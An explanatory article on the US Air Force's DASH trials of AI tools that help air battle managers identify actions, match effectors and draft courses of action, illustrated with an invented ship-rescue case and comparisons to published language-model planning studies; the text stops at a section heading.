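# Air Force experiments with AI-generated courses of action for human battle managers

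## What the Air Force tested and who took part

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week trials in which the US Air Force brings software developers and air battle managers together to build AI decision tools and try them in simulated combat. "Decision advantage" is the Air Force's phrase for the ability to make better decisions faster than an adversary. The first three trials, held in Las Vegas in 2025, each dealt with one decision that crews make during an air battle: what to do about an object, which weapon to use against a target, or how to draw up a full plan. Two more trials followed in 2026. Officials reported that the tools worked many times faster than human crews and, in one trial, more accurately.

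### Battle managers and their plans

An air battle manager is an officer who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight. Some work in control centers on the ground, others in radar aircraft such as the E-3. Paulson, in *Air Battle Managers*, compares the job to that of an offensive coordinator, the coach who calls the plays in American football. Lt. Col. Shahin Namazi, who trains these crews, told Brown (2025), in *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, that battle managers receive information from units and sensors across a whole theater and sometimes from across the globe. They have to use it to allocate and direct aircraft in real time so that the operation meets the commander's intent, a broad statement of what the commander wants to achieve. The crews also include enlisted operators, several of whom tried the DASH tools.

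Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager in the second trial, described the work in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A simple tasking puts a bomb on an airplane. A harder one may require one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Finding all of those together, Mohan said, "is a very slow process."

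A course of action, or COA, is a proposed plan that sets out which forces do what, when and with what support, to reach a stated goal. The term is much older than the DASH trials. *Course of Action*, an entry by AIAI, an AI institute at the University of Edinburgh, cites a 1994 Defense Department dictionary that defines it as "the scheme adopted to accomplish a task or mission." In that older usage, a COA went into a senior commander's estimate along with a time-phased database of combat and support forces. The plans in DASH are far smaller. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official article on the third trial, calls them "battle COAs", such as a long-range strike or the re-basing of aircraft. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target along several routes. Each route has its own risks and needs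 its own mix of refueling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of air defenses, so each is a separate COA.

Battle managers often lack the authority to order such plans themselves. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to execute a space or cyber effect and instead prepares options for a general, as a staff officer would. Software that drafts COAs therefore takes over staff work, and someone with the authority still has to choose among the options.

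Officials most often cite the volume of information as the reason for handing that work to software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the 2025 trials, spoke of the number of objects, targets and data that a war against a near-equal opponent would produce. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helped lead the series, described sitting at a battle manager's scope during the third trial as "an eye-opening experience."

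Battle managers may also overlook assets they know less well. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without putting an aircraft at risk. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A program that lists every available asset does not default to the familiar ones, though it can propose only what its developers have loaded into it.

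The trials belong to a larger modernization effort with two easily confused names, the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) and the Department of the Air Force (DAF) Battle Network. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* (2021) described ABMS as the Air Force's attempt at a next-generation command and control system, with shared data in the cloud and AI to speed up decisions. The name now also refers to a division that builds the data network between sensors, systems and weapons, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Advanced Battle Management System*. The DAF Battle Network is the wider "system-of-systems" that the department, which contains both the Air Force and the Space Force, wants to assemble. Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* describes it as the Air Force's contribution to a Pentagon plan for connecting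 all the services.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

The table lists the experiments. ShOC-N is the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, the Air Force battle laboratory that hosted every trial and entered its own software team. An effector is anything that can produce a desired effect on a target, such as a missile, a jammer or a cyber tool.

| Trial | Held | Decision under test | Software teams | Operators' nations | Official account |
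|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against an object | Four companies, one ShOC-N team | US, Canada | June 16, 2025 |
| DASH 2 | July to August 2025 | Which effector best suits a target | Six companies, one ShOC-N team | US; no ally named | September 19, 2025 |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | A full course of action | Six companies, one ShOC-N team | US, Canada, UK | January 5, 2026 |
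| MASH | May 2026 | All three decisions in one workflow | Six companies, one ShOC-N team | US; four allied nations observed | June 30, 2026 |
| DASH of July 2026 | July 2026 | Actions against targets, and courses of action | Industry and military teams, number not stated | US; no ally named | By September 9, 2026 |

The three decisions of 2025 come from the Transformational Model, the Air Force's breakdown of command and control into 52 decisions, and the output of each feeds the next. The first covers more than targeting, since the possible actions for an "entity" range from attack to rescue and resupply (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Brown mentions a "sprint" held at ShOC-N before DASH 1, in September 2024, in which airmen and companies used the Transformational Model to generate battle courses of action.

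Some published dates for the series are wrong. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* puts DASH 2 in September and DASH 3 in December 2025. Official photographs show DASH 2 under way on July 29, and a picture by Nesbitt (2025), in *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, shows Ohlund briefing DASH 3 participants on September 24. Claude also told reporters in September that he had watched the start of DASH 3 the week before. The Nellis Air Force Base news listing gives the release dates for both trials. The DASH 3 release came more than three months after the trial.

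DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, was the first trial to combine tools for several decisions and the first in which members of another service, the Space Force, took an active part. The July 2026 trial returned to the DASH name, and Henley's photograph (2026) of a briefing there is dated July 23. A Guardian (a Space Force officer or enlisted member) led the crew, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Edwards (2026) covered the trial for the trade press on September 9 in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Officials had earlier said in some interviews that there would be three trials in 2026, and in others that there would be four, but no account of one after July had appeared by early December.

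### Who ran them

The ABMS Cross-Functional Team led the trials. Despite its name, it is separate from the division that builds the ABMS network. It belongs to Air Force Futures, a headquarters planning staff, and writes the operational requirements that acquisition offices and industry must meet. Col. Christopher Cannon spoke for the team after DASH 1 and Ohlund after the later trials, so most of the published results come from their statements. The team also created the Transformational Model, and Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the model's validity was one of two hypotheses tested in 2025. The other concerned decision advantage and whether industry had tools the Air Force could soon buy. The team was therefore testing its own idea, which is normal during development but a less reliable way to find out whether the idea works.

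The 805th Combat Training Squadron is also called ShOC-N. For DASH 1, its staff wrote the combat scenario, ran the simulation and instructed the operators. Its programmers also built tools alongside the companies, so the squadron was both host and entrant. In DASH 3, these roles were partly separate. The military team consisted of airmen from the Cross-Functional Team, ShOC-N coders and operators, while a different group of developers helped run the experiment.

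The Air Force Research Laboratory was a partner in 2025 and a co-leader by July 2026. Its staff helped pick the companies for DASH 3 from those whose proposals showed the best grasp of the problem. The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing studies how people perform with their equipment. At DASH 2 it collected data on the operators' performance, their workload and how they worked with the tools, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The wing is the most likely source of any detailed evidence from the trials about the operators.

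DefenseScoop withheld the names of the six companies in DASH 2 at the Air Force's request, and the Air Force did not name those in DASH 3 either. Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that many of the DASH 2 companies returned for DASH 3. Outsiders therefore cannot match scores to products or tell how much of any improvement between the two trials came from companies taking part a second time.

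The operators came from active-duty squadrons and, in DASH 1, also from the Air National Guard. Ohlund described the DASH 3 group as a mix of junior and senior people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that one of the junior members was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The airman's background matters a good deal when comparing human scores with machine scores. The official articles do not give the number of operators in any of the trials.

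### The part of the allies

Canadian and British personnel served as operators in the trials they joined. In DASH 1, Royal Canadian Air Force battle managers formed a mixed staff with Americans and worked with the software teams. In DASH 3, personnel from the Royal Canadian Air Force and the Royal Air Force "were sitting just as the U.S. operators were," Ohlund told SIGNAL Media. They also rotated through the positions in the same way. The published DASH 3 results do not separate operators by nation.

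It is unclear whether any ally took part in DASH 2, but probably none did. The official article names no foreign operators, and the reporter who was there mentioned only Air Force personnel and industry teams. Henley writes of collaboration with coalition partners "throughout the 2025 DASH series," but does not say that Canadians or Britons took part in the second trial. Allies had a smaller role at MASH than in DASH 3, since the four nations, which Henley does not name, only watched.

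The 2025 trials took place at the Howard Hughes Operations Center, an off-base ShOC-N site in downtown Las Vegas that the Air Force originally designed as a software factory. Everything there was unclassified, which made foreign participation easier. Real command and control networks and real weapons data are classified, and certifying new software for use with them can take months. Because the trials used unclassified stand-ins for the data, companies could bring their code and allies could send officers without waiting for that process. Finney said the barrier was intentionally low to let allies and coalition partners take part.

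Operators who normally work with actual performance data had to use approximations, which Breaking Defense counted among the things that made DASH 3 unfamiliar to them. The tools used the same approximate data, and none of the 2025 results comes from a tool running on the networks and data that crews would use in a war.

### What the public can read

Most public information about DASH comes from one Air Force public affairs writer, Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing, the parent unit of the 805th. She wrote the official accounts of DASH 1, DASH 3, MASH and the July 2026 trial. The DASH 2 article on the Department of War's site has no byline, but SIGNAL Media attributes the same figures to a report by Henley. These articles are useful for establishing who took part and where and when the trials happened, but they are publicity, and the people they quote organized the trials or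 took part in them.

Interviews are a second source, and some are franker. Claude told reporters at a conference in September 2025 that not every machine-made plan in DASH 2 was completely viable, which The War Zone contrasted with the enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier. When Breaking Defense called Ohlund for a follow-up, he listed caveats to the DASH 3 comparison. Secondhand reporting also contains mistakes. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* presents the Transformational Model as AI, but it is a way of dividing command and control into decisions.

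DefenseScoop observed part of the two-week DASH 2 trial and spoke there to battle managers and developers. Its report seems to be the only published eyewitness account of any of the five trials by anyone independent of the organizers.

The 711th Human Performance Wing and the Air Force Research Laboratory do not appear to have published a technical report on the trials. One may exist with restricted distribution, since the wing did collect data. The closest public document is *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), a reprint of the press article on DASH 1 by CSIAC, a Defense Department technical information center. Officials called the figures from all three 2025 trials "initial" when they released them, and they have not released final figures. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis of MASH was still going on. The official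 article on the July 2026 trial mentions quantitative data but does not include any.

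## Choosing which decision to give to software

"Manage the air battle" is too broad a task for a programmer to write software for or an evaluator to score. To test software, the Air Force needed smaller tasks, each of which a company could program within two weeks and a crew could do by hand for comparison. It took these tasks from the Transformational Model, which career air battle manager Col. Jonathan Zall and the ABMS Cross-Functional Team began building in January 2022.

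### The model and its 13 battle management decisions

The work started with an order from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. Brig. Gen. Daniel Clayton, who led the team in early 2024, recalled in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* that Kendall wanted specific, measurable improvements to command and control. The team soon found that the armed services practiced command and control so differently that they had no shared description of it on which to base measurements.

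Zall's team responded by listing decisions using model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a system as linked diagrams in a formal notation and specify each part's inputs and outputs. Each entry in the model, called a decision function or "subfunction", records one decision that someone has to make and the information it requires. The 52 functions fall into four areas, which DefenseScoop lists as battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13 functions, and battle planning had 12 when Clayton spoke. The products of battle planning include the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions.

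Public sources name eight of the 13 functions. The Air Force tested three of them in 2025, "perceive actionable entity", "match effectors" and "generate battle courses of action". SIGNAL's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort*, from September 2022, adds "parse order and plans", "search domain" and "apply priorities". FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* adds facilitating coordination and collaboration, and improving situational understanding. Some of these early names may have changed, since the team then called match effectors "Match Effect". A ninth function may be "Posture and Sustain Assets". The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL Solicitation* (2026), the notice for the July 2026 trial, sought tools for it without specifying which area it belongs to, and Henley does not mention it in the official account of that trial.

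Zall's team chose to model the decisions that any force has to make, whatever its equipment and organization, rather than what crews do now. Zall called these decisions the "must do". Analysts had watched command and control at Air Force headquarters in the Pacific and Europe, and Zall told FedScoop that they could describe the process but could not tell whether it was any good. Officials also thought that companies had based demonstrations on flawed or outdated pictures of the job, so the software might only produce bad decisions sooner. Brig. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the matching acquisition office, compared an F-15 to a noun and its mission to a verb when he spoke to the Mitchell Institute audience. He said the model keeps only the verbs because in software the nouns change every 18 to 24 months.

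A model of an ideal is harder to check than a description. If crews do something that the model omits, its designers can always answer that the crews are doing it wrong. In the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), the notice that invited companies to DASH 1, the service said that it had deduced the 13 functions from five assumptions about combat:

- No two entities are in identical states at the same time.
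- Forces are unevenly distributed.
- The situation changes over time.
- Information is incomplete and uncertain.
- Missions are difficult and resources are limited.

All five are reasonable, but they would also apply to a city fire department, and the notice does not show how they lead to 13 functions rather than 10 or 20. The Air Force also calls the functions "orthogonal", meaning that they do not overlap. This claim is about how the designers divided the functions, and it needs separate evidence.

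### From an object to possible actions

The Air Force gave the same reason for automating each of the three functions it tested in 2025: existing systems display information and leave the decision to people. That is presumably true of most of the other ten functions too. A more practical reason may be that each of the three produces a list or plan that an evaluator can count and score, which would be difficult for "facilitate coordination and collaboration". The three functions also form a chain, illustrated below with an invented case.

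At noon, a cargo ship with a crew of twelve loses engine power 12 nautical miles from a reef. It drifts toward the reef at two knots, so it will hit it at 18:00.

The "perceive actionable entity" function starts from what the crew knows about an object, which in this example is the ship's position, its drift, the weather and the people aboard. It determines which actions, including rescue as well as attack, are possible, permissible and desirable, and how long each will remain so. The U.S. Air Force defines its output as a stream of "BattleEffects". Each one specifies a change in the object's state, the limits that apply (such as rules of engagement) and the period in which the change can happen. The function must also identify conflicts between effects.

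For the drifting ship, the output might contain two effects:

- **Stop the drift.** The ship goes from adrift to under tow. The window closes at 17:00, to leave an hour's margin before the reef. The tow must stay out of a neighboring country's waters.
- **Remove the crew.** Twelve people go from the ship to shore. The window closes at 17:30, and the wind must stay below the limit for helicopters.

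The two effects conflict, because a tow needs people on deck to handle the line. Towing the ship to the nearest harbor is not on the list. It would be possible and desirable, but the harbor belongs to the neighboring country, which has not given permission. The list also does not include who will do any of this.

### From actions to ranked capabilities

*DAF Issues RFP for Human-Machine Teaming Decision Advantage Sprint* (Jamison, 2025) reports that the Air Force and its research laboratory requested proposals for the "match effectors" function in May 2025. The request, carried on the tender site BidNet Direct, defines the function as considering which units, platforms or weapon systems "can and may" achieve a particular effect, alone or in prearranged packages, and ranking them. The inputs are the BattleEffects, the available effectors, what those effectors can deliver, and the uncertainty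 in all of these. The output is a "partially ordered set" of matches between effects and effectors.

That mathematical term matters. In a full ranking, any two options can be put in order. In a partial one, some pairs have no order. One natural rule is that option *a* ranks above option *b* only if *a* is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here are four invented candidates for stopping the drift:

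| Candidate | Reaches the ship | Chance of stopping the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Repair team by helicopter | 13:00 | 40% |
| Patrol ship with a towline | 14:00 | 60% |
| Harbor tug | 16:00 | 90% |
| Older tug | 16:30 | 80% |

The harbor tug would arrive sooner than the older tug and is more likely to succeed. The other five pairs can't be ranked on these two measures alone, because in each pair the candidate that arrives sooner is less likely to succeed. To rank all four, someone has to decide how many percentage points of success an hour is worth. That isn't obvious, since an early arrival leaves time for a second attempt, and it depends on the commander's priorities. Any tool that outputs a single ranked list has this tradeoff built in, even if the operator can't see it.

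The request for proposals also called for tools to estimate probabilities over the orderings themselves. Arrival times and success rates are estimates, so the harbor tug is only probably better than the older one. Henley gives a simpler description of the function as the Air Force used it in May 2026. It takes a list of effects and ranks the capabilities best suited to each, one effect at a time.

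### From a match to a plan

The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) defined "generate battle courses of action" as taking a matched effect and effector, finding what other effects must support them, and building a "web of events". The web has to get the main effector to its goal and leave every participant in a sensible position afterward. It may contain several paths, and the function describes each path by its usefulness to the mission, its cost and its risks in both directions. The Air Force noted that people did almost all of this work at the time, using software that only presented information.

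Suppose the harbor tug is the match. The cargo ship's crew has never handled a heavy towline, so two specialists have to come by helicopter. The helicopter needs an hour to fly each way. If it drops the specialists at 15:30 and goes home to refuel, it cannot return before the ship hits the reef, and the crew then has no way off if the tow fails. A planner could solve this by sending the patrol ship as well, for its landing deck. The plan would then run as follows:

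1. The patrol ship and the tug leave at noon, and the patrol ship arrives at 14:00.
2. The helicopter leaves at 14:30, lowers the specialists at 15:30 and waits on the patrol ship's deck.
3. The tug arrives at 16:00 and has the line attached by 16:30.
4. If the line is not holding by 16:45, the helicopter starts lifting people off.
5. Otherwise the tug takes the ship to a permitted port, and the helicopter and patrol ship go back to their bases.

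The match contained one vessel, and the plan contains two vessels, an aircraft, a schedule and a fallback. A second path might start with the repair team and keep the tug in reserve, but it would use more helicopter hours.

According to the BidNet Direct listing of the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the service sought proposals for this function in July 2025. It expected the tools to produce more plans than people could analyze by hand, and suggested displaying them as a hypergraph. A link in a hypergraph can join any number of points, rather than just two as in an ordinary graph. This suits an event such as attaching the towline, where the tug, the ship and the specialists have to be in place together.

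The same text's opening definition of "generate battle courses of action" mistakenly repeats the definition of "match effectors" word for word, including the part about ranking. The next paragraph gives the proper definition, so the error probably did no harm, but companies received the same initial description for two functions that supposedly do not overlap.

### Reasons for dividing the work

Companies benefit most obviously, because a developer who knows a function's inputs and required outputs can start work without years of experience in battle management. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the team taught companies the model, the requirements and the expected outputs, and left everything in between to them. The jobs are also small enough to buy cheaply. For the July 2026 trial, the U.S. Air Force offered each company at most $36,000 and estimated a total of $216,000, which would pay for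 six companies at the maximum.

Dividing the work also makes measurement possible, because an evaluator cannot count missed decisions until someone has defined what a decision is. For its 2024 sprint on courses of action, the U.S. Air Force hypothesized that changing the software while keeping the function the same would move the average and spread of the team's performance away from the baseline. The team had already tried this with match effectors. Clayton told the Mitchell Institute audience that the team recorded a baseline in the summer of 2023 and added new software in December. He said the software did "move the needle" but gave no figures.

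Units can also transfer functions that are defined without reference to a particular aircraft or headquarters. In *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2024), a call for comments on the draft model, the U.S. Air Force asked how units could divide the functions among themselves to gain capacity and resilience. For example, one control center might match effectors for another that had lost its communications. Clayton also noticed that an intelligence officer who pairs a sensor with a target makes essentially the same decision as a battle manager who pairs a weapon with one. If that is right, two communities that have always bought separate software could share a tool.

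### What the division can miss

In the ship case, the helicopter is probably the best match for removing the crew, but the plan for the tug needs the same helicopter to deliver the specialists. A tool that ranks capabilities for one effect at a time cannot account for this, because the need for specialists appears only in the planning step, after the ranking is finished. The best matches for each effect may therefore be impossible to carry out together.

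The function's definition provides part of the remedy. As Henley describes it, the planning tool repeats its work for the next-ranked matches, so a planner can fall back on the second choice. That helps with a single effect, but when two effects compete for one aircraft, a person or program has to consider all the plans together. Crews also do not seem to separate matching from support planning. Mohan's example of a hard tasking included supporting assets as well as weapons, even though it came from DASH 2, a trial of matching alone.

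Cropsey's argument for dividing the problem is weaker than it seems, because making each part manageable does not address how the parts interact. He told the Mitchell Institute audience that modern combat has become so complex that commanders can no longer predict what an action will lead to, and concluded that engineers must "thin slice" the problem until a person can solve each piece. But the unpredictability he described, which systems theorists call emergent behavior, comes from those interactions.

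Errors in one step can also carry through to later steps. If the ship is really drifting at three knots, it will strike the reef at 16:00, just as the tug arrives. The matching and planning tools may both work perfectly on the figures they received, and an evaluator who judges the plan against those same figures will pass it. If each of three steps is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole chain is right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This number is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and a good operator would catch some of them. The Air Force expected matching tools to account for uncertainty in the BattleEffects, but its summary of what a BattleEffect contains lists the change of state, the limits and the time window, with no measure of confidence.

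People who plan together also learn things that no one has entered into the software. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on Army command posts, describes how staff sections exchange information to build "shared mental models", a common understanding of one another's roles, capabilities and intentions. Research has linked these models to better team performance. During such an exchange, someone might mention that the helicopter's winch has been sticking. If software passes a match straight to a planning tool, the crew loses that chance to mention the winch unless they create another.

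Some judgments don't clearly fit any of the three functions. For example, a telephone call to the neighboring government might open the nearest harbor and make the problem easy. None of the functions covers this, because permission is a fixed limit in all three. The call might belong under "facilitate coordination and collaboration", which the DASH trials have not tested.

The hardest judgment in the case comes early, in the model's first function. Zall told Brown that the model helps to separate tasks that suit machines from decisions that require moral judgment, which should stay with people. Yet the first function includes judging what is "desirable" and "permissible". Keeping twelve people aboard to help with a towline risks their lives to save a ship. If the tool drops the evacuation from its list as less desirable, nothing in the matching or planning steps will bring the question up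 again. Because one function can contain both routine work and moral judgment, handing over whole functions does not by itself keep the moral decisions with people.

A fast, accurate matching tool in the trials would be evidence that software can match effectors, but not that the 13 functions are the right way to divide the task. Clayton blurred this distinction in 2024 when, after one successful experiment, he said the team had to repeat it 24 more times to validate each of the battle management and planning functions. To test the division, the Air Force would have to compare it with another one, or with a single tool that handles the whole task, and the official accounts describe no such comparison. In its call for comments, the Air Force asked companies whether using the model to write requirements could have negative consequences, but it does not appear to have published their answers.

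Zall has been more careful than some of the model's promoters. Clayton predicted that people would one day rank it with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the best-known American theory of combat decisions. Zall told DefenseScoop in July 2025 that he was not sure the model had completely transformed the Air Force's modernization of command and control. He called the model a theory that lets the team run experiments, and added, "We're not professional scientists." He thought the experiments had shown that applying modern computing to battle management was technically feasible.

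## Building the tools and preparing their data

Once the Air Force had chosen a decision function, software teams had about two weeks to build a microservice for it, a small program that does one job and plugs into a larger system. The September 2024 sprint on courses of action had allowed only five days. Eight companies and a ShOC-N team spent three days refining their software with advice from battle managers, who then tried it out for two days, according to Henley in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. Cannon said afterward that "some of the teams" had produced a microservice that made the decision for the human.

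### The two weeks in order

The U.S. Air Force planned DASH 1 as follows, with at most four people from each company:

| Dates in 2025 | Planned work |
|---|---|
| March 31 | Lessons on the decision function, then a first run of the scenario |
| April 1 to 4 | Coding |
| April 7 | Optional trial run of the scenario, more coding |
| April 8 | Last coding, first of the final runs |
| April 9 to 10 | Final runs with the software |

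Developers therefore had six working days at most, which fits Cannon's description of the tools to Henley as "a week's worth of coding."

In the first run, the crew worked without any AI tools while the developers watched. This gave the evaluators a baseline and showed the developers where a crew's time goes. The Transformational Model deliberately leaves out what crews do now, but the developers seem to have needed to see that too. They learned from the model what their tools should output, and they learned the vocabulary and the order of the work from the crews. Mohan told DefenseScoop that the sessions in DASH 2 "helped basically teach the vendors to speak the language."

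The companies in DASH 2 tested their code in 45-minute simulations called "vulnerabilities", or VULs. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, then ShOC-N's director of operations, described the scenario as a generic fight between red and blue, in which aircraft cross to the red side, drop a bomb or shoot something down, and leave. Developers often sat beside the battle managers and noted their corrections. Some also ran through the simulation themselves while airmen explained the problem. Mohan saw improvement at each stage, from the first demonstration to the first test with data and then the final simulations.

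In DASH 1, the Air Force specified the tools' output but not its format or the interface, and developers changed the interfaces during the sprint in response to operators' comments. Henley reports that the tools needed little training, which is encouraging, but these operators had spent days telling developers what to change. A crew that first uses the tool in its own control center might need more training.

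By July 2026, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory was measuring each run and showing the results to companies and operators in real time, according to Henley. This gave developers measurements as well as opinions to work from, and let them see within minutes whether a change helped. But developers who can see their scores may tune their software to them, so a final test needs scenarios they have not practiced on.

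### What the operator saw in DASH 2

Senior Airman Besner Carranza, one of the operators, told DefenseScoop that each tasking order appeared in the crew's own system and the company's tool copied it. The tool then listed the effectors available in the crew's area of responsibility, with the best match first, and often gave reasons for the ranking. The battle manager chose from the list. Carranza said the hard part of the job was that "we get so many taskings at once."

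For the drifting cargo ship, such a list might put the harbor tug first because it has a 90 percent chance of stopping the drift and arrives an hour before the window closes. A battle manager who knows the tug is in dry dock can reject that option at once. The stated reason also includes the figures behind the ranking, so someone can notice if the arrival time is wrong.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Battle managers don't read 300 options during a fight, so the software in practice rejects most of them by placing them far down the list. In its request for proposals, the U.S. Air Force also wanted the tools to "expose uncertainties, gaps, and conflicts" in the matches. Carranza describes the ranking and the reasons but no display of that kind.

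### Software that can rank and plan

The simplest suitable program starts from a table. Each row is a capability, and the columns hold its position, speed, availability and possible effects. The program uses rules to remove capabilities that cannot do the job in time or lack permission, then sorts the rest with a formula. To draft a whole plan, it searches through combinations of actions and drops those that break a rule. If a plan has five supporting jobs and ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations (10⁵), too many for a crew to check, though a computer can do it quickly. A programmer can trace a bad answer to a row or a rule, but the program ignores any factor that has no column in the table.

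Ranking one job at a time can still assign the same helicopter twice. Optimization software avoids this by scoring complete assignments. Suppose that the helicopter and the patrol ship could each do either of two jobs for the cargo ship, with these invented chances of success:

| | Deliver the towing specialists | Remove the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 90% | 90% |
| Patrol ship | 30% | 80% |

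The helicopter ranks first for both jobs but has time for only one. If it removes the crew, the patrol ship must deliver the specialists, and the chance that both jobs succeed is 27 percent (0.9 × 0.3, assuming that the two are independent). If the helicopter delivers the specialists and the ship removes the crew, the chance is 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8). An optimizer set to maximize the chance of both would select the second assignment. That assignment also lowers the crew's chance of rescue from 90 to 80 percent, which a commander may not accept for the sake of a tow. The optimizer's choice will not reflect that concern unless somebody has written it into the goal. Researchers call the military version of this the weapon-target assignment problem.

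Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The models can then take in orders and briefings written in ordinary prose and write a plan in reply, without anyone having to build a table first. The risk is hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in the data, such as a reference to a tanker that isn't there.

A developer can also combine these methods. For example, a language model might turn a chat message into a table row, an optimizer might choose the match, and the language model might then explain the choice. The explanation can sound right but have little to do with how the optimizer reached its answer, unless the developer generates it from the calculation itself.

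### What is known about the companies' methods

The Air Force has published very little about which of these methods the teams used. One company, Raft, identified itself in an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions, saying it had shown two products at a DASH event. The first, StarSage, was the "decision engine". The second was a platform that combined data, AI agents, and both large and "limited" language models. Together they processed simulated radar, data-link, chat and voice feeds and produced BattleEffects. Since BattleEffects are the output of "perceive actionable entity", the event was probably DASH 1. Raft also advertised a 99 percent success rate against hostile formations, but did not explain in the announcement how it counted a success or whether a language model made any of the choices.

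An unnamed industry participant in DASH 1 used the term "agentic AI" when speaking to Henley, and Breaking Defense used it for software that starts tasks without waiting for a prompt. The term describes how a program runs but doesn't specify whether its answers come from a rule, an optimizer or a language model.

Ohlund told Henley that the organizers were still watching for hallucinations in DASH 3, especially from language models that had not learned military jargon and acronyms in training. This suggests at least one team used a language model, but he did not say how many did or whether the best-scoring tool used one. A buyer therefore cannot use the DASH results as evidence for or against language models in this job.

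### Language models in published tests

The methods of an earlier experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory are public. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 draft plans for a battle in a modified copy of the video game StarCraft II. The task was to move 16 friendly units across a river over four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective.

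The researchers gave the model a prompt with the mission, a description of the terrain, the type and position of every unit, and short excerpts from military doctrine. They did not retrain it. The model had to give each friendly unit one command, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy. It drafted plans within seconds and would revise them if a person commented in plain English.

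A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that was lost or retreated across a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Comments raised the scores further. The best version's mean score was 3.4 percent below that of a human expert.

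The comparison with the expert has limits. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier AI systems. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it issued one set of orders at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle. The expert was in effect playing the game with a mouse and keyboard, so the test did not compare two planners. The enemy mostly held fixed positions. Because the game is nearly deterministic, the 50 runs are closer to five independent results, one for each plan.

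The human comments also supplied some of the tactics. Every plan received the same two comments, written in advance. One told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the other told it to split most of the force in two and attack the artillery. The higher scores show that the model could follow good advice from a person, which is useful in a staff assistant.

The prompt's sample plan also contains errors. It uses a movement command that is not on the list of permitted commands, and it addresses an order for an aviation unit to the infantry unit's number. GPT-4 evidently worked despite these errors. A stricter program would have rejected the sample, which might have been inconvenient but would have exposed them.

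GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. The strongest models run in the cloud, which secret networks cannot connect to. The DASH trials avoided this problem by staying unclassified. More recently, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) took it up by testing smaller models on a laptop with no internet connection, for use by the Brazilian Air Force. Their system finds passages in military manuals and uses them to answer questions, citing the source, but it does not draft plans.

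Four image analysts and the system took the same ten-question test on a manual for identifying electronic equipment such as radars. Three analysts scored 10 and the fourth scored 8. The system also scored 8. Dantas and colleagues describe this as matching the human score, though it matches only the lowest one. The system took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average.

That time is for answers alone. When the same model also had to write a justification of two to four lines, it took 20.3 minutes and still scored 8. A smaller model dropped from 7 correct answers to 5 when it had to justify them, although the researchers had also changed a setting that controls randomness. With ten questions and four people, these results are only a first indication, but they are a reason to ask whether a company measured its tool's speed with explanations switched on. The researchers have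 not yet tested analysts working with the system's help.

Dantas and colleagues also let users correct their system, much as DASH operators gave corrections in person. If a user marks an answer as bad and adds a comment, the comment becomes a standing instruction for later answers. In one test, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and got them within two turns. A mistaken correction would presumably also persist, so someone has to review the instructions as they accumulate.

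### The briefing package and the common data layer

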